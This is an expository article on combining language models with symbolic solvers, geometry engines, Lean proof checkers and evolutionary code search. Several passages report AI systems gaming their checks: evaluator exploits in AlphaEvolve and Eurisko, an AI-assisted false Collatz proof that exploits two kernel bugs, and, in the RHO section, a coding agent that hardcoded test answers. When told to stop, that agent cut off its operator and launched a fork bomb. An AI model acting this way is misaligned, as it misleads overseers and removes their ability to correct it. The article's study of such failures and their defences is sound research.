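Most models did much better with new symbols than with familiar symbols that had been given new meanings. They could use the supplied rules, but often used the usual meaning of + instead. According to CosmicAI's *Exploring the question “Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning…”*, a summary from the astronomy institute the team is affiliated with, only Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently well on every kind of task.

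Even Gemini had trouble with longer programs, scoring 69% on complicated computer-generated ones with the usual meanings and 39% with swapped meanings. When the models had to list every step and the rule behind it, none got more than 35% of the short programs right. The test's correct answers came from an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the rules one at a time. Newer models may do better, but an interpreter applies changed rules as reliably as the usual ones.

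### Planning with and without a planner

Planning was long a clear case for using an external solver. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions, such as loading a parcel, driving to London and unloading it, that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 new planning tasks in a formal language, allowed them no tools, and checked every plan with a separate program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, the best planner 234, GPT-5 205 and the much older GPT-3.5 none.

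Results varied widely between kinds of task. Gemini solved all 45 tasks in one group where the best planner overall solved 30, but only 16 of the 45 tasks about planetary rovers, where that planner solved 31. Replacing all the names with random strings makes no difference to a planner, but it cut Gemini's total to 231 and GPT-5's to 152. Gemini sometimes recognised a well-known puzzle despite the random names, so its training may still have helped it.

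*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested models alone and with a planner on easier tasks. The planner raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate from 77% to 92% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 75% to 90%. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% either way. But GPT-5.4, a stronger model than GPT-5-mini, did much better with the planner than alone, and with it got a perfect score on three of the four sets of tasks. A planner can therefore improve even a strong model's accuracy, and its value has to be measured for each model.

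### Accuracy, cost and guarantees

*Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) shows that hand-written symbolic methods help less as language models improve. It describes a system that proves properties of computer programs, using both a language model and hand-written methods that suggest useful facts. On 323 problems, the symbolic suggestions let the system solve 36 more with Llama 3.1 8B, 15 more with GPT-OSS-20B and no more with GPT-OSS-120B, which found the same facts itself. The suggestions still saved computing time with GPT-OSS-120B, because they let the system solve 75 of the problems without calling a language model.

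The evidence that a solver improves accuracy is strongest when the model is small, or when people have stated the rules exactly but the rules conflict with what the model has learned. A solver also helps with calculations that have many steps. It is a poor fit for contracts, because so much depends on what isn't written in them, and using one made the results worse.

Even when a strong language model is accurate, a solver can need much less computing power. Corrêa and colleagues' planners typically solved a task within seconds on one processor core, while the language models needed large GPU clusters. *ReaComp* (2026) turns records of a model's reasoning into reusable solvers. These solvers then run without a language model and do best on long problems where models tend to fail.

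A solver can also prove that something is impossible. A simple program can check a language model's timetable against every constraint, but if the model doesn't find a timetable, one may still exist. A solver that rules out every possibility can prove that no timetable meets the constraints, or that no plan is shorter than the one it found. In the park, it could prove that a visitor over 65 with only $30 cannot get in however many credits they buy, if the formulas describe the park's rules correctly.

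## Deduction engines and proof checkers in AI mathematics

In the park example, the solver answered the whole question once a language model had translated it. AI systems for mathematics also use hand-written programs in two narrower roles. Deduction engines work out what follows from a network's suggestions, and checkers accept or reject finished proofs.

### AlphaGeometry's engine

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system, proves theorems about points, lines and circles. It pairs a small language model with DDAR, a hand-written engine that does all the deduction. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students.

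DD stands for deductive database, a set of if–then rules that the engine applies by forward chaining. One rule is that if the points A, B, P and Q lie on the same circle, the angles APB and AQB are equal. The engine applies the rules repeatedly until a full pass adds no new facts.

AR stands for algebraic reasoning, which handles long chains of equal angles, lengths and ratios. The engine turns each of these facts into a linear equation. Ratios fit this form because the logarithm of AB/CD is log AB − log CD. Suppose a, b, c and d are the logarithms of four lengths, and the engine knows that

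a − b = b − c

d − c = a − d

The first equation gives a + c = 2b and the second gives a + c = 2d, so b = d and two of the segments are equally long. The engine finds such consequences for all its equations at once by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations.

The engine alternates between the rules and the algebra. If a rule shows that two lines are parallel, the engine adds an equation to the algebra, and any equality that follows from the algebra becomes a new fact for the rules. The engine stops when neither produces anything new, usually after a few seconds and at most a few minutes.

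People can read the engine's rules, but the rule files do not describe everything it does. *Newclid* (Sicca, Xia and colleagues, 2024) rewrote the engine and found that it also applied rules that existed only in its code. The engine takes some facts, such as that three points do not lie on one line, from the coordinates of a diagram instead of proving them.

### A proof that needs an extra point

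Deduction rules never introduce new points, yet many geometry proofs need a point that the problem does not mention. AlphaGeometry's language model generates these points. Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of proving that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB = AC.

1. The engine deduces what it can from AB = AC and stops without reaching the goal.
2. The language model suggests a new point D, the midpoint of BC.
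3. The engine now has two more facts, which are that BD = DC and that D lies on the line BC.
4. The triangles ABD and ACD have equal sides, because AB = AC, BD = DC and they share AD. The angles ABD and DCA are therefore equal.
5. Because D lies on BC, these are also the angles ABC and BCA, and the proof is complete.

If the model had suggested a useless point, the engine would have stalled again and the model would have suggested another. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot make the proof wrong, as long as the point exists and the engine's rules are correct. On hard problems, the program explores up to 512 sequences of suggestions in parallel, each up to 16 points long.

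The engine also produced the model's training data. Trinh and colleagues generated almost a billion random sets of starting facts and had the engine deduce everything it could from each. A tracing program then worked back from each conclusion to the facts that the proof needed. If the proof used a point that was not in the theorem's statement, the model learned to suggest that point. This produced 100 million different theorems without any human-written proofs, and about 9 million of them had proofs that used extra points.

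Tracing also works on finished proofs. For a problem from the 2004 IMO, it showed that AlphaGeometry's proof never used the condition that one point was a midpoint, so AlphaGeometry had proved a more general theorem than the one it was given.

### How much the network adds

Trinh and colleagues tested several versions of the system on 30 IMO problems. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) later used the same problems to test HAGeo, which has no neural network.

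| System | Source of extra points | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction rules without algebra | None | 7 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine | None | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine | GPT-4, a general language model | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine | Older hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | Its own language model | 25 |
| HAGeo's engine | None | 15 |
| HAGeo's engine | Random choice | 25 |
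| HAGeo | New hand-written heuristics | 28 |

In the 2024 results, adding algebraic reasoning to the deduction engine solved seven more problems, and adding the trained model solved another eleven. Using GPT-4 in place of the trained model added only one. AlphaGeometry's model seems to have learned from the engine's proofs what the engine could deduce from an added point. When Trinh and colleagues left proofs without extra points out of the training data, the system solved 21 problems instead of 25.

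Sicca and colleagues argue that these results overstate the network's importance. On a larger set of 231 problems, the engine with the older heuristics solved 92.2% and AlphaGeometry solved 98.7%. The gap is much smaller than on the IMO problems, where the figures were 60% and 83%. But the larger set is also easier, so there was less room to improve, and AlphaGeometry still reduced the number of unsolved problems from 18 to 3.

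HAGeo is stronger evidence for their view. It computes coordinates for the diagram and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that lies on a circle. It adds a few of these points, reruns the engine, and repeats this up to 4,096 times. The older heuristics were narrower. One added the midpoint of a particular segment if the midpoints of two others were already in the diagram.

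Choosing points at random worked as well as AlphaGeometry's model on these problems, largely because HAGeo's faster engine let it try many more points. HAGeo's engine took 1.75 seconds per problem on average, whereas AlphaGeometry's took 42.77 seconds on the same machine.

Duan and colleagues also collected 409 problems that were harder on average. With roughly equal numbers of attempts, AlphaGeometry solved 177, random points 204, and HAGeo's heuristics 263. HAGeo and the random method used the same engine, so the heuristics account for the difference of 59 problems. The comparison with AlphaGeometry is less informative because AlphaGeometry used a slower engine, and its search was much smaller than in its original test.

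With four times as many attempts, HAGeo solved 287 of the 409 problems. GenesisGeo, a system with a small neural network that also takes the diagram as input, solved 278 (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *GenesisGeo*). Hand-written heuristics were therefore still competitive in 2025, in a subject where people can state exactly what makes a point promising. They depended on a great deal of search, as Sutton would expect. Even with that search, HAGeo solved only 9 of the 65 hardest problems.

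Duan and colleagues also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong. Its solution to a 2020 problem relies on three points lying on one line, which no earlier step proves. An engine with correct rules could not have produced this step, so the program probably contained a mistake. Nobody had written a separate program to check the engine's proofs. An IMO gold medallist read HAGeo's proofs.

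### AlphaGeometry2 and the general models

For Google DeepMind's next version, described in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) rewrote the engine to run more than 300 times faster and trained larger language models. The models now receive the engine's deductions as input before they suggest a point, and parallel searches share the facts they prove. The extended formal language for stating problems covers 88% of the IMO's geometry problems since 2000, up from 66%.

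AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of 50 problems, slightly more than the 40.9 of an average gold medallist. Its deduction engine alone solved 16. The network also needed a lot of search to find useful suggestions. On 26 problems that required extra points, a model that gave only its most likely suggestion solved 2, and one that tried 32 suggestions solved 9.

Most of the remaining failures came from the hand-written part. Six of the 50 problems involved inequalities or a variable number of points, which the formal language could not express. The other two needed advanced techniques that the engine did not have. Ju and Dong (2026) point out in *AI for Mathematics* that systems like this need an engine built for their subject and often cannot be used for another without major changes.

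General language models have no such restriction, but in early 2025 they performed far worse. Chervonyi and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini reasoning model solved none of the 50 problems. That July, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the IMO without a geometry engine or a proof checker. Each solved five of the six problems, including the geometry problem, and wrote its proofs in ordinary English. Olympiad geometry therefore no longer requires an engine, though an engine still needs far less computing power than a large language model.

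People had to read and grade those English proofs. That is practical for six problems, but AI systems can write long proofs much faster than mathematicians can read them.

### How Lean checks a proof

AlphaProof was trained using Lean, a proof system and programming language in which people can write mathematics, before it attempted the 2024 IMO problems alongside AlphaGeometry2. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes how the problems were divided between the two systems. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. AlphaGeometry2 handled the geometry problem because Lean's mathematics library lacked many of the concepts needed to state such problems.

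In Lean, a proof is a kind of function. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Suppose the library already contains two such functions:

- f turns a proof that a number is divisible by 12 into a proof that it is divisible by 6.
- g turns a proof that a number is divisible by 6 into a proof that it is divisible by 3.

To prove in Lean that every number divisible by 12 is divisible by 3, one can take a proof p that the number is divisible by 12 and write g(f(p)), where f turns a proof of divisibility by 12 into a proof of divisibility by 6, and g turns that into a proof of divisibility by 3. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, works through this expression from the inside out. It checks that p is the kind of proof f takes, that f(p) is the kind g takes, and that the result is a proof of what the theorem states. It would reject g(p), because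 g takes a proof of divisibility by 6. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* compares this to a compiler rejecting a program that passes text to a function that expects a number.

The kernel's check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it. A language model may guess, and a search program may contain bugs, but both must produce a complete proof that the kernel accepts. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a set of course notes, makes this requirement the first law of a small proof system. The kernel must check the finished proof against the original goal, which the search program cannot alter.

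A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement from true premises. A sound checker rejects a flawed proof even if it is nearly right, whereas the evaluator in an evolutionary search gives each candidate a score. The checker cannot determine whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, which *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describes as the one thing a proof assistant cannot guarantee.

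### Relying on the kernel

Lean became part of how AI companies announced mathematical results in 2026. A timeline from the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists several such announcements from August and September. OpenAI provided Lean proofs with its progress on ten research problems, and Anthropic did the same for new results about the Riemann zeta function. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped show that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes are at most 186 apart, a result that also came with a Lean proof. Anthropic also announced a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

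Few people needed Lean to be confident in Fermat's Last Theorem, because mathematicians had accepted Andrew Wiles's proof since the 1990s. The kernel matters more for a new theorem with a long AI-written proof, because it may be the only thing that has checked every step.

Programmers rely on the Lean kernel in the same way. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used AI systems to prove that cryptographic code for the Ethereum blockchain was correct. They wrote in May that because the kernel checks every proof, "AI output cannot compromise soundness". That is true only if the kernel has no bugs that an AI system could exploit, and within three months people working with AI had found two such bugs.

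### The bugs of 2026

In March 2026, before the trouble with Lean, seven soundness bugs came to light in Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq. *Machine Logic*'s "Why is it all in the kernel?" notes that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too.

A soundness bug in Lean matters even if it affects only a rarely used feature, because it could allow a proof of False, a statement that should have no proof. A proof of False, like contradictory premises, would let anyone "prove" any theorem and its negation.

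Patrick Hulin found the first Lean bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the release that fixed it on July 22. The kernel accepted certain definitions whose values contained undefined variables. An attacker could exploit this only by running a program in the same process as the kernel. Lean allows such programs because people use them to construct proofs, but a malicious one could already make Lean accept a false proof in cruder ways.

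The Lean FRO recommends a tool called comparator for proofs from untrusted authors. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, comparator builds the submitted file in a sandbox that restricts what the file's programs can do. It can then check the proof with a second kernel as well as Lean's own. The first bug did not affect comparator.

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, which relied on the second bug, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture concerns a procedure that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. From 6, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and mathematicians have tried to settle the question for nearly a century.

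Kumar's "disproof", produced with AI assistance, was invalid. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained the kernel bug in an analysis that skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean lets people define nested data types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles a nested type by building an auxiliary type. If the original type had a parameter that its contents never used, this parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel did not check the expression supplied for it. An invalid expression there made it possible to prove False.

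Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because an earlier part of Lean checks the expression before it reaches the kernel. Kumar's proof used a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later. De Moura stresses that the fault was in Lean's implementation and that the logic behind Lean is still consistent.

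### Why two checkers accepted the same proof

The Collatz "disproof" also passed nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda checked the expression that Lean skipped, but the week-old version that accepted the proof had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a field from a piece of data, nanoda did not verify the name of the data's type. The proof got past both kernels by placing its invalid expression where Lean did not check it, in a form that nanoda wrongly accepted.

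Suppose two clerks screen letters for forgeries. One never opens attachments, and the other opens them but never checks the letterhead. Each would catch some forgeries that the other misses, but both would miss an attached invoice with a false letterhead.

If two checkers each missed one bad proof in a thousand and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in a million. This calculation works for accidental mistakes, but not when someone knows of a bug in each checker and writes a proof to exploit both. Training that rewards a model whenever a checker accepts its proof could also push the model toward proofs that exploit bugs, without anyone intending to cheat. GPT-5 did something similar on the logic problems described earlier, when it added the conclusion to the premises.

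It is unclear how the AI system Kumar used came to combine the two bugs. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it, a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggests that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

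A second checker still made the attack harder by requiring it to exploit two bugs instead of one. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release with the fix, therefore advises anyone who may receive malicious proofs to update both programs. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* adds that some of the fixed soundness bugs also affect comparator, unless users run it with an external checker such as nanoda.

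### Many checkers with some of the same mistakes

By late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests proof checkers for Lean, listed 36 of them. They were written in languages as varied as Rust, Haskell, COBOL and Fortran, though some were variants of the same program. The site runs each checker on a set of valid proofs and 97 invalid ones. Lean's official kernel and the checker nanoda both rejected all 97, but nine others accepted at least one.

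The checkers' mistakes also overlap. Six of the nine accept the same invalid proof, and those six are written in five different programming languages, so using a different language evidently does not keep a programmer from misunderstanding the same rule. Copying also spreads mistakes. The checker lean4lean shared the bug behind the Collatz "disproof" because its author had translated that part from Lean's official kernel.

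Rechecking proofs takes little computing time. The official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to recheck Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and the fastest checker takes about one minute. In its plan for September 2026 to February 2027, the Lean FRO (2026) aims to make independent checks routine for every user. One command will recheck a project with an alternative kernel, and another, called "paranoid", will use all the kernels that come with Lean.

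These programs all check the same proof in the same logic. Mathematicians can get a more independent check by rewriting the proof in a different proof assistant, as they did in July 2026 for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which states that certain polynomial maps always have a polynomial inverse. Levent Alpöge announced the counterexample on July 20, crediting Anthropic's Claude Fable with work that led to it. Lean proofs appeared the same day, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verified it in Isabelle. A bug in Lean's kernel could not have affected the Isabelle proof. But this counterexample is a single explicit map that a computer can check by algebra, and rewriting a proof as long as that of Fermat's Last Theorem would take far more work.

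Another approach is to prove that the checker is correct. Kumar's company uses Candle, a checker he helped write, which has such a proof. He published the Collatz "disproof" partly to publicise the company, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

### Faults outside the kernel

Even when Lean's kernel is correct, another part of Lean can misreport what the kernel has checked. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) presented a nonsensical proof of the theorem, only a few lines long, that Lean displayed with a blue tick. The "proof" exploited a bug in a basic function for extracting part of a text string, not a fault in the kernel. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Trail of Bits, a security company, found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

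In practice, Lean users have to trust both the kernel and the programs that pass the proof to it and report the result, although LambdaClass writes that they need to trust only the kernel. Comparator and separate checkers reduce the risk from those other programs because they do not rely on the display in the user's editor.

People can also read suspicious proofs. The LessWrong post reports that everyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Anthropic's Claude, could tell it was a cheat. People read a proof of a famous conjecture closely, and they are likely to notice an unusual program that sends definitions straight to the kernel. An obscure lemma in the middle of a very long proof would get less attention. The post's author has bet that within a year a false proof will get past the checkers and both human and AI reviewers.

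## Evolving programs from hand-written parts

An evolutionary search keeps the higher-scoring programs, alters or combines them, and repeats. Its evaluator therefore has to score failed attempts by how close they came, whereas a proof checker only has to accept or reject. People write the evaluator, choose the primitives and mark any code that the search may not change.

### Early evolved programs

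In the 1970s John Holland of the University of Michigan applied evolution to if–then rules. In his learning classifier systems, a rule's condition is a string of the characters 0, 1 and #, where # matches either digit. Suppose an office uses three digits to record whether a letter comes from a supplier, contains "invoice" and is handwritten. The condition 11# matches any supplier's letter that contains "invoice", handwritten or not. Each rule has a strength, which rises when the rule contributes to a reward, and the program makes new rules by recombining strong ones. People choose what the digits stand for and what earns a reward, but they don't write the final rules.

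Before Cyc, Doug Lenat wrote the Automated Mathematician, which started with 115 concepts from elementary set theory. He claimed that it arrived at the natural numbers, multiplication and primes. Funes writes in *Discovery in AI* that Lenat intended its successor, Eurisko, to discover its own heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide a search, so that it could make discoveries in any subject. Eurisko did not achieve this goal.

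Lenat also reported an early case of cheating. Eurisko rated its heuristics partly by the discoveries credited to them. One new heuristic reached almost the highest rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable idea appeared. Heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat added, so he finally made a small part of the program impossible for them to change.

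Genetic programming, which John Koza developed and popularised around 1990, breeds whole programs by swapping parts between them. Suppose someone wants a formula that turns 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 6 and 12. They allow the variable x, whole numbers, addition and multiplication, and score each formula by its total error:

| Formula | Results for 1, 2 and 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| x × 3 | 3, 6, 9 | 4 |
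| x + (x + 1) | 3, 5, 7 | 7 |
| x × (x + 1) | 2, 6, 12 | 0 |

The search can make the perfect formula from the two imperfect ones by replacing the 3 in one with the (x + 1) from the other. If people had left multiplication out of the primitives, the search could never have produced a correct formula. Most random swaps are useless, and *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes genetic programming as prone to combinatorial explosion.

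### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a language model instead of random swaps to change programs. The user provides a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify. The model proposes edits to some of the better programs so far, and the evaluation function runs and scores each new version. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code using thousands of model outputs, while its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions.

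In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. One was the kissing problem, which asks how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. For flat discs, the answer is six. In 11 dimensions, the best arrangement previously known had 592 balls.

To search for an arrangement of 593 balls, the evaluator places balls of radius 1 around the central one, with their centres at distance 2 from its centre. Two balls overlap if the distance d between their centres is less than 2, and the evaluator then adds a penalty of 2 − d. The arrangement is valid if the total is zero. The penalty falls as overlapping balls move apart, so it measures the search's progress towards a valid arrangement. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. Rounding errors often keep a computer from reaching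 exactly zero, so the mathematicians look for a total below about 10⁻²⁰ and then prove that a valid arrangement exists nearby.

AlphaEvolve usually evolved programs to search for such arrangements instead of writing them out directly. Each program had a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, and started from the best arrangement found so far. A single slow call to the language model could therefore launch a fast search through millions of arrangements.

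AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems, beat it on several and fell short on others. Expert advice made a large difference. On one problem about sets of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve beat the record only after the team gave it code for a known construction. On another, its results improved immediately when the team gave it the set size that was possible, without explaining how to build such a set.

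### Loopholes in the evaluator

The first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried involved sliding a copy of a curve along the original and measuring how much they overlap. The evaluator estimated the overlap numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any curve, and it always ended up with highly irregular ones that exploited the estimation method and got impossibly high scores. For example, a curve with narrow spikes at exactly the points an evaluator samples can be measured as tall everywhere.

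Georgiev and colleagues write that they would now allow only step functions, which are flat on intervals of a fixed width. A computer can calculate the overlap of these functions exactly, so this restriction would close the loophole without anyone having to anticipate every irregular curve. The researchers found similar exploits when an evaluator checked a condition, such as a function being positive, only at selected points.

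Making the evaluator's code read-only does not stop candidate programs from exploiting it, because it still has to handle whatever they give it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. In one experiment, the evolved program defined a new kind of list and changed what its "length" meant. A language model checked each experiment's design for known loopholes before the search began and caught many of them, but users still often found that a rising score came from a loophole. They learned to start with short runs, fix the evaluator and restart before committing to a search of several days.

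A score that guides the search well can also reward the wrong result. One of the mathematicians wanted a small number of hyperplanes, the higher-dimensional equivalent of planes, that together slice every edge of a figure. Counting only complete solutions could not guide the search, because all incomplete solutions scored the same. Partial credit for slicing most of the edges would help, but the mathematician warned that solutions for 99% of the edges look very different from solutions for all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested partial credit with a high penalty for each missed edge.

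In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, the mathematician Bérczi (2026) describes his work on singularities, points where a geometric shape crosses itself or comes to a sharp tip. Mathematicians try to remove singularities by repeating an operation called a blow-up. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, a measure of complexity that keeps falling. Bérczi wrote a fixed simulator of the process and let AlphaEvolve change only the function that turned 26 features of a singularity into a rank.

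In the first few runs, some functions used information about time, such as how many components the blow-ups had created so far. This count rises as the process goes on, so a function can use it to make the rank fall without measuring the singularity. To prevent this, Bérczi removed the functions' access to the history and required that the same features always give the same rank.

He ran about eleven experiments and spent most of his time on the test cases, features and scoring rules rather than on tuning the model. One evolved function scored perfectly on 71 singularities, but he found a counterexample to a conjecture he had based on it. He expanded the test set to 100 singularities, including the counterexamples, and evolved another function that also scored perfectly. He presents the general claims it suggests as conjectures, since 100 successful tests do not prove that a function works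 for every singularity of that kind.

### Better programs or better numbers

A program's score may also rise because its numbers were adjusted while its method stayed the same. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. A language model classified every edit, and its labels largely agreed with people's labels on a sample of 200. Adjusting numerical constants was the most common kind of edit. Changes to a program's overall design were less common but more likely to raise its score. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

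Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and used a standard optimiser to adjust only their constants, with 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the adjusted program did at least as well as the best program from the whole run. The later part of these runs was therefore often an inefficient way to fit constants, which doesn't require a language model.

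One study rescored four systems' programs for programming contest problems on private tests that the search had not used. Two of the systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of their problems. Each run had only 100 steps, and the study did not include AlphaEvolve, whose longer searches may behave differently.

### RHO

*RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) evolves the code that controls a robot arm. Each candidate is a repository of Python files that can call fixed services. Some services are neural networks that find a named object in a camera image or suggest how to grip it. Others are conventional routines that calculate joint angles, move the arm or close the gripper. The evolved code determines which services to call, in what order, and what to do when one fails.

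A coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run programs, makes the changes. It gets up to 150 turns to revise a copy of an existing repository. During this time it can try the code on a simulated robot, read error messages and ask another model what changed between two images. RHO then runs the old version (the parent) and the new one (the child) on the same small batch of trials. It accepts the child if

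Σ s(child, τ) > Σ s(parent, τ), summed over every trial τ in the batch

where s is a reward between 0 and 1. If the parent scores 0.4 and 0.1 on two trials and the child scores 0.3 and 0.5, RHO accepts the child, because 0.8 is more than 0.5. In part of one experiment it also accepted ties.

An accepted child then runs on a larger set of validation trials. RHO does not simply keep the programs with the highest averages. It keeps a Pareto frontier, which here means a set of programs that includes the best one found so far for each validation trial. Suppose there are three trials:

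| Program | Lifting | Stacking | Wiping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

RHO keeps all three programs because each is the best at something. If a new program, D, scores 0.9 for lifting, 0.3 for stacking and 0.7 for wiping, it equals A at lifting and beats C at wiping, so RHO can drop both. RHO keeps B despite its low average because later programs may build on B's method of stacking. When the search ends, RHO deploys the program with the highest average.

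Elmaaroufi and colleagues compared RHO with CaP-Agent0, the best earlier agent that controls robots by writing code, and with two learned policies, π0.5 and OpenVLA. A learned policy is a neural network that turns images and instructions directly into movements. These are the percentages of simulated trials in which each system succeeded:

| System | LIBERO-PRO | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| RHO | 45.0 | 70.0 |
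| CaP-Agent0, with repeated attempts and visual feedback | 18.17 | 68.29 |
| CaP-Agent0, with one attempt and no visual feedback | not reported | 24.0 |
| π0.5 | 12.83 | not reported |
| OpenVLA | 0.0 | not reported |

On Robosuite, RHO succeeded in 490 of 700 trials and CaP-Agent0 in 478. RHO's lead comes entirely from one of the seven tasks, in which one arm hands an object to another. RHO succeeded in 86 of 100 handovers and CaP-Agent0 in 20. On the other six tasks, CaP-Agent0 led 458 to 404. RHO's clearer advantage is that its finished program runs without a language model writing or correcting code, whereas CaP-Agent0 makes up to 66 model calls per trial. But RHO must first search for that program, which on Robosuite took 79 hours and about $2,800 of model use.

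RHO's lead on LIBERO-PRO is much larger. This benchmark modifies the tasks of an older one, LIBERO, by moving the objects or changing the instructions. RHO had practised on the original tasks in simulation, and π0.5 had learned from demonstrations of them. When the instructions changed, π0.5 almost always failed, while RHO's program could look for the newly named object. The comparison with CaP-Agent0 is less even, because that agent writes new code during each trial and had no comparable practice.

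Elmaaroufi and colleagues also tested whether prescribing the form of the code helps. With the model Qwen3.6-27B, RHO scored 35.0% on Robosuite when the agent could organise the program freely, and 18.1% when it had to write a finite state machine, a program made of explicit states and transitions. This fits Sutton's argument that built-in human ideas about a solution can limit a search.

### Cheating and isolation

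In early runs, RHO's coding agent cheated by writing solutions for particular test trials into the program. When the researchers told one agent to stop, it cut off the operator's connection to the computer and started a fork bomb, a program that copies itself until the computer runs out of resources. Elmaaroufi and colleagues concluded that verbal correction was not enough to contain an agent under pressure to raise a score.

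They then separated the agent from everything that determines its score. The agent's workspace no longer contains the evaluator's code, the lists of test trials or other information about the benchmark. A separate program passes only approved requests to the simulated robot, and a check rejects any child that has altered a protected file. Lenat had protected part of Eurisko for the same reason, but RHO's agent can also run commands on a computer, so it needed stricter isolation.

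These checks found no violations in the main Robosuite run. The researchers did not repeat the run without the isolation, so they could not measure how much cheating it prevented.

### Readable code that nobody designed

RHO's final program is symbolic but not hand-engineered. People can read it and list the services it calls. An audit of the Robosuite program found that it imports only Python's standard library and a numerical package, and has no code for contacting a language model. People chose the primitives, so they know what kinds of command the program can give the robot, but they did not choose the conditions under which it gives them.

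RHO's worst result on LIBERO-PRO shows the benefits and limits of readable code most clearly. RHO scored 12.2% on tasks where the target object had moved and another object had taken its place, while CaP-Agent0 scored 21.8%. Elmaaroufi and colleagues traced 325 of RHO's 439 failures to one function, which was supposed to check whether the robot had lifted the object. After a missed grip, the function looked for the object again, mistook the new object or visual noise for it, and reported success. The robot then moved its empty gripper to the basket and opened it. In the other 114 failures, the program used up its 12 attempts on a list of hand positions that suited the object's old location.

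The main problem was the evolved code, not the neural networks, which still located the moved object and suggested usable grips, although with less confidence. The code had grown from 427 to 2,016 lines in 30 generations, mostly by adding special cases and hand positions. It never succeeded with cream cheese, tomato sauce or chocolate pudding, for which it had no special case. The program was as brittle as an expert system, but a search had added its special cases because they raised the training score.

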